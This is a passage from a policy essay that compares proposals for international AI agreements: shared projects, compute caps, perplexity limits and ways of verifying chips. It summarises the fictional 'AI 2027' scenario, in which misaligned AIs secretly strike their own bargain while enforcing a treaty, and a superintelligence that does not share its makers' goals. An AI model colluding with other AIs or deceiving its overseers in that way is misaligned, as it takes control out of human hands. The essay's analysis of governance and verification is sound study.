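The voting rules are less protective. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, while major ones, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those votes lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, just over two-thirds. It would then need only the support of five of the other eight founders to make a major decision.

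China is not a founder, because the draft assumes that Washington would refuse. The draft also leaves out Taiwan, partly to make it easier for China to join later. In return for giving up frontier training, China would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a small number of shares and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The plan is designed mainly for allies, and Beijing seems very unlikely to accept these terms from a body with an American majority.

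In 2023, Andrea Miotti and two colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

### The deal in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the leading American laboratory slows down, accepts outside oversight and builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. China's superintelligence is less capable and does not share its makers' goals. The United States negotiates a deal that gives the Chinese AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation (summarised in TBPN Digest's *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next*, 2025).

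The scenario also includes a treaty in 2028. According to the study notes in Knowt's *AI 2027*, the treaty relies on chips that reveal tampering and on an AI called Consensus-1 that enforces the terms, but misaligned AIs make the real bargain with each other. A story cannot show that governments would behave this way, but this one does identify a weakness in any agreement that comes so late. Officials would depend on AI systems to design checks that no person could fully understand.

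The table sets out what two powers would have to settle under each design.

| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Single developer | "AI 2027" deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Who directs a joint laboratory | Which companies do the work, and who chooses them | Who directs the only laboratory allowed to build advanced AI | Which AI enforces the terms, and who checks it |
| Votes | Equal votes, so either side can block | Shares, so one side can have a majority | Whether either side can stop a training run | None; more computing power brings better terms |
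| Security | How much to publish | Who holds the weights and the kill switches | Where the building is and who guards it | A chip design that both sides trust |
| Use of results | Both sides use everything | Income follows shares; military use needs its own rules | How to divide the benefits | How to divide resources, even in space |
| Exit | A leaver keeps what it has learned | What happens to a leaver's shares and its part of the weights | How to stop a leaver from restarting its own programme | Whether anyone can leave once an AI enforces the deal |

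Voting shares and exit terms are the hardest to settle between two equal partners. A 52 per cent share of the votes gives one partner control, and an even split lets either stop the project. Exit terms are harder to settle than they are for the International Space Station, because a departing partner could take a copy of the model.

A shared project would not necessarily slow AI down. Forethought accepts that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but considers this an acceptable tradeoff for a project with enough of a lead to pause for a few months at a dangerous point. The argument depends on the project having that lead, which is doubtful if China stays outside.

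### A limit without a shared project

Other proposals would have countries agree not to build the dangerous technology instead of building it together. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system that takes more than an agreed amount of computing to develop. The fullest proposal of this kind so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

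Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers could train models that predate the agreement for no more than 10²³ further operations. The 10²⁴ cap is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order and below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the cap in mid-2025.

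The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the data centre and approve each mid-sized training run in writing, and developers could use only techniques from an approved list. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or AI chips more efficient. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving problems in controlling AI. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

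The draft mainly restricts training, on the assumption that running existing models is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable in August 2025, but warned that it would fail once AI could do a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even so, an agreement signed now would probably have to cover the use of models as well as their training, and use is much harder to monitor.

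Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a more permissive deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe. The United States and China would agree to a verified ban on only "runaway intelligence explosions", in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Superintelligence would still arrive, but in 2040, after about a decade of work on making it safe.

### What a limit should measure

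Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested another measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It comes from the probability *p* that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next:

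log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, and 2 if that probability is one half. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it also reflects more efficient training methods, which can improve a model without extra computing. OpenAI published scores for 13 models, measured on code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

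However, the score covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and use tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining score, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just above GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

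Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. American and Chinese developers would need a common test in more than one language and have to keep it secret from the people training the models.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer would need a bad score to pass the test, so it could leave some kinds of text out of pretraining and teach the missing skills afterwards.

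Anthropic's September measures are an alternative. They track how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures track the dangers a limit is meant to prevent more directly, but they rely on the company's own records and judgements. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check them. A rival government would want its own evaluators, and Anthropic could hardly admit Chinese ones without American permission.

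The companies addressed these ideas to other developers. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let developers pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. A treaty would need to specify where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not address these questions.

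### How to check a limit

Operations are a cruder measure than perplexity, but outsiders can verify them more easily because a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those clusters could operate only at declared sites. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits, since 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

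| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Registers, sales records and monitoring of chip factories | What the chips are doing; chips that someone hid before the count; small clusters |
| Inspections | Staff match chips to the register, confirm that idle ones are off and visit suspicious sites | Sites that nobody suspects; work that a developer stops before the visit |
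| Hardware records | Chips log their work, and inspectors rerun samples to see if the logs are true | Chips outside the system; false logs from chips that someone has tampered with |
| Power and network readings | Training currently needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does | New training methods that need less traffic |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Satellites, intercepted messages and people who report violations | Small, loyal teams with ordinary equipment |

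Counting chips works best for new ones because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But China is building its own supply chain, and foreign monitors would need access to it. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

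Hardware records could eventually replace many visits, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that a capable state could not secretly defeat. Until then, either inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be off.

The rules for surprise inspections have a serious flaw, which is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council agrees by consensus, and both countries sit on the council. The draft lets each country keep using its own intelligence services, which helps, but satellite images cannot show what a chip is computing. A better rule would guarantee each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other cannot veto.

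Combining verification methods covers some of the gaps in each. The operators of a hidden cluster won't provide honest logs, but its electricity use, the sale of its chips, or technicians who know its location could still reveal it. This evidence is weaker for smaller clusters.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days would need about 29,000 chips if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed.

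Better algorithms reduce that number. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, while the MIRI draft uses an older estimate of threefold. The table shows how many chips would achieve the same result in 100 days at each rate.

| Years later | Operations needed (sixfold) | Chips (sixfold) | Chips (threefold) |
|---|---|---|---|
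| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 1,100 |

Two years after a cap was fixed at 10²⁶, a developer could match the original model with less than a thirtieth of the permitted computing. The cluster needed would also have shrunk from a size that intelligence services can probably find to one that they might miss. Even MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would permit an equally capable model after about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or a little over four years at the threefold rate.

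Neither rate is reliable enough to write into a treaty. Progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own. The estimates also depend on how large a model researchers test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Small clusters may therefore become dangerous more slowly than the table suggests. But improvement could speed up if AI systems do more of the research.

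Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. It singled out Plan A, which would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that every cluster able to exploit them is monitored. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

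Governments could lower the cap every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters and would disturb more ordinary users. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. That might reveal a large secret programme, but a handful of people can discover a better algorithm and send it to others in an email.

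### Objections to sharing and to limiting

Critics worry that either approach would concentrate power. The danger is greater with a shared project, which would own the most powerful technology in the world. Forethought replies that a coalition is safer than a single government because each member wants checks on the others. That argument is less convincing for a project with only two members, who could agree to act at everyone else's expense. A limit would not produce such a technology, but it would give governments new powers to monitor data centres and scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control superintelligence. They may be right, but their draft agreement would give the United States and China vetoes over AI in every member country.

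Theft is also mainly a risk of sharing models. More partners mean more staff and buildings to secure, and splitting the encrypted weights protects the model only while it stays encrypted. A limit should avoid this risk because each country keeps its own models, but the MIRI draft does not avoid it entirely. It would require developers to show the agreement's technical body all the code and data for a mid-sized training run, and to hand over copies of the model on request. It would also entitle the American and Chinese governments to all the information this body receives. Read literally, these terms could give each country the other's models, though only fairly small ones. Negotiators could avoid the problem by having inspectors examine models on the owner's premises.

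Cheating threatens both approaches. A member of a shared project could run a secret programme at home using methods learned from its partners. A country that cheated on a limit would have to work without that help, but it could gain more because everyone else would have stopped. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody gains from being first to build something that kills everyone. That deters only a government that believes it, and one that doubts the danger would see an opportunity. Their draft therefore allows sanctions, then sabotage and finally military attacks on data centres. This threat might work against a small state, but the United States and China would be unlikely to carry it out against each other because doing so would risk nuclear war.

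The leader has its own reasons to refuse. Sharing would directly increase the follower's capability. In exchange, Forethought's proposal would give the United States a voting majority, help with the costs and first claim on scarce chips. That might satisfy Washington if the partners were Britain and Japan, but not if the partner were China, for the reasons described in the relative-gains model. Under a low cap, the follower would receive nothing, but the leader's best developers would have to stop and wait. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement. They estimate that lead at only about six months, the time they thought a Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone.

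An American official might still prefer to bargain later, from a stronger position, as the United States does in "AI 2027". Scher and colleagues reply that waiting makes a limit harder to verify, because chips spread, secret facilities become more likely and algorithms come to need less computing power.
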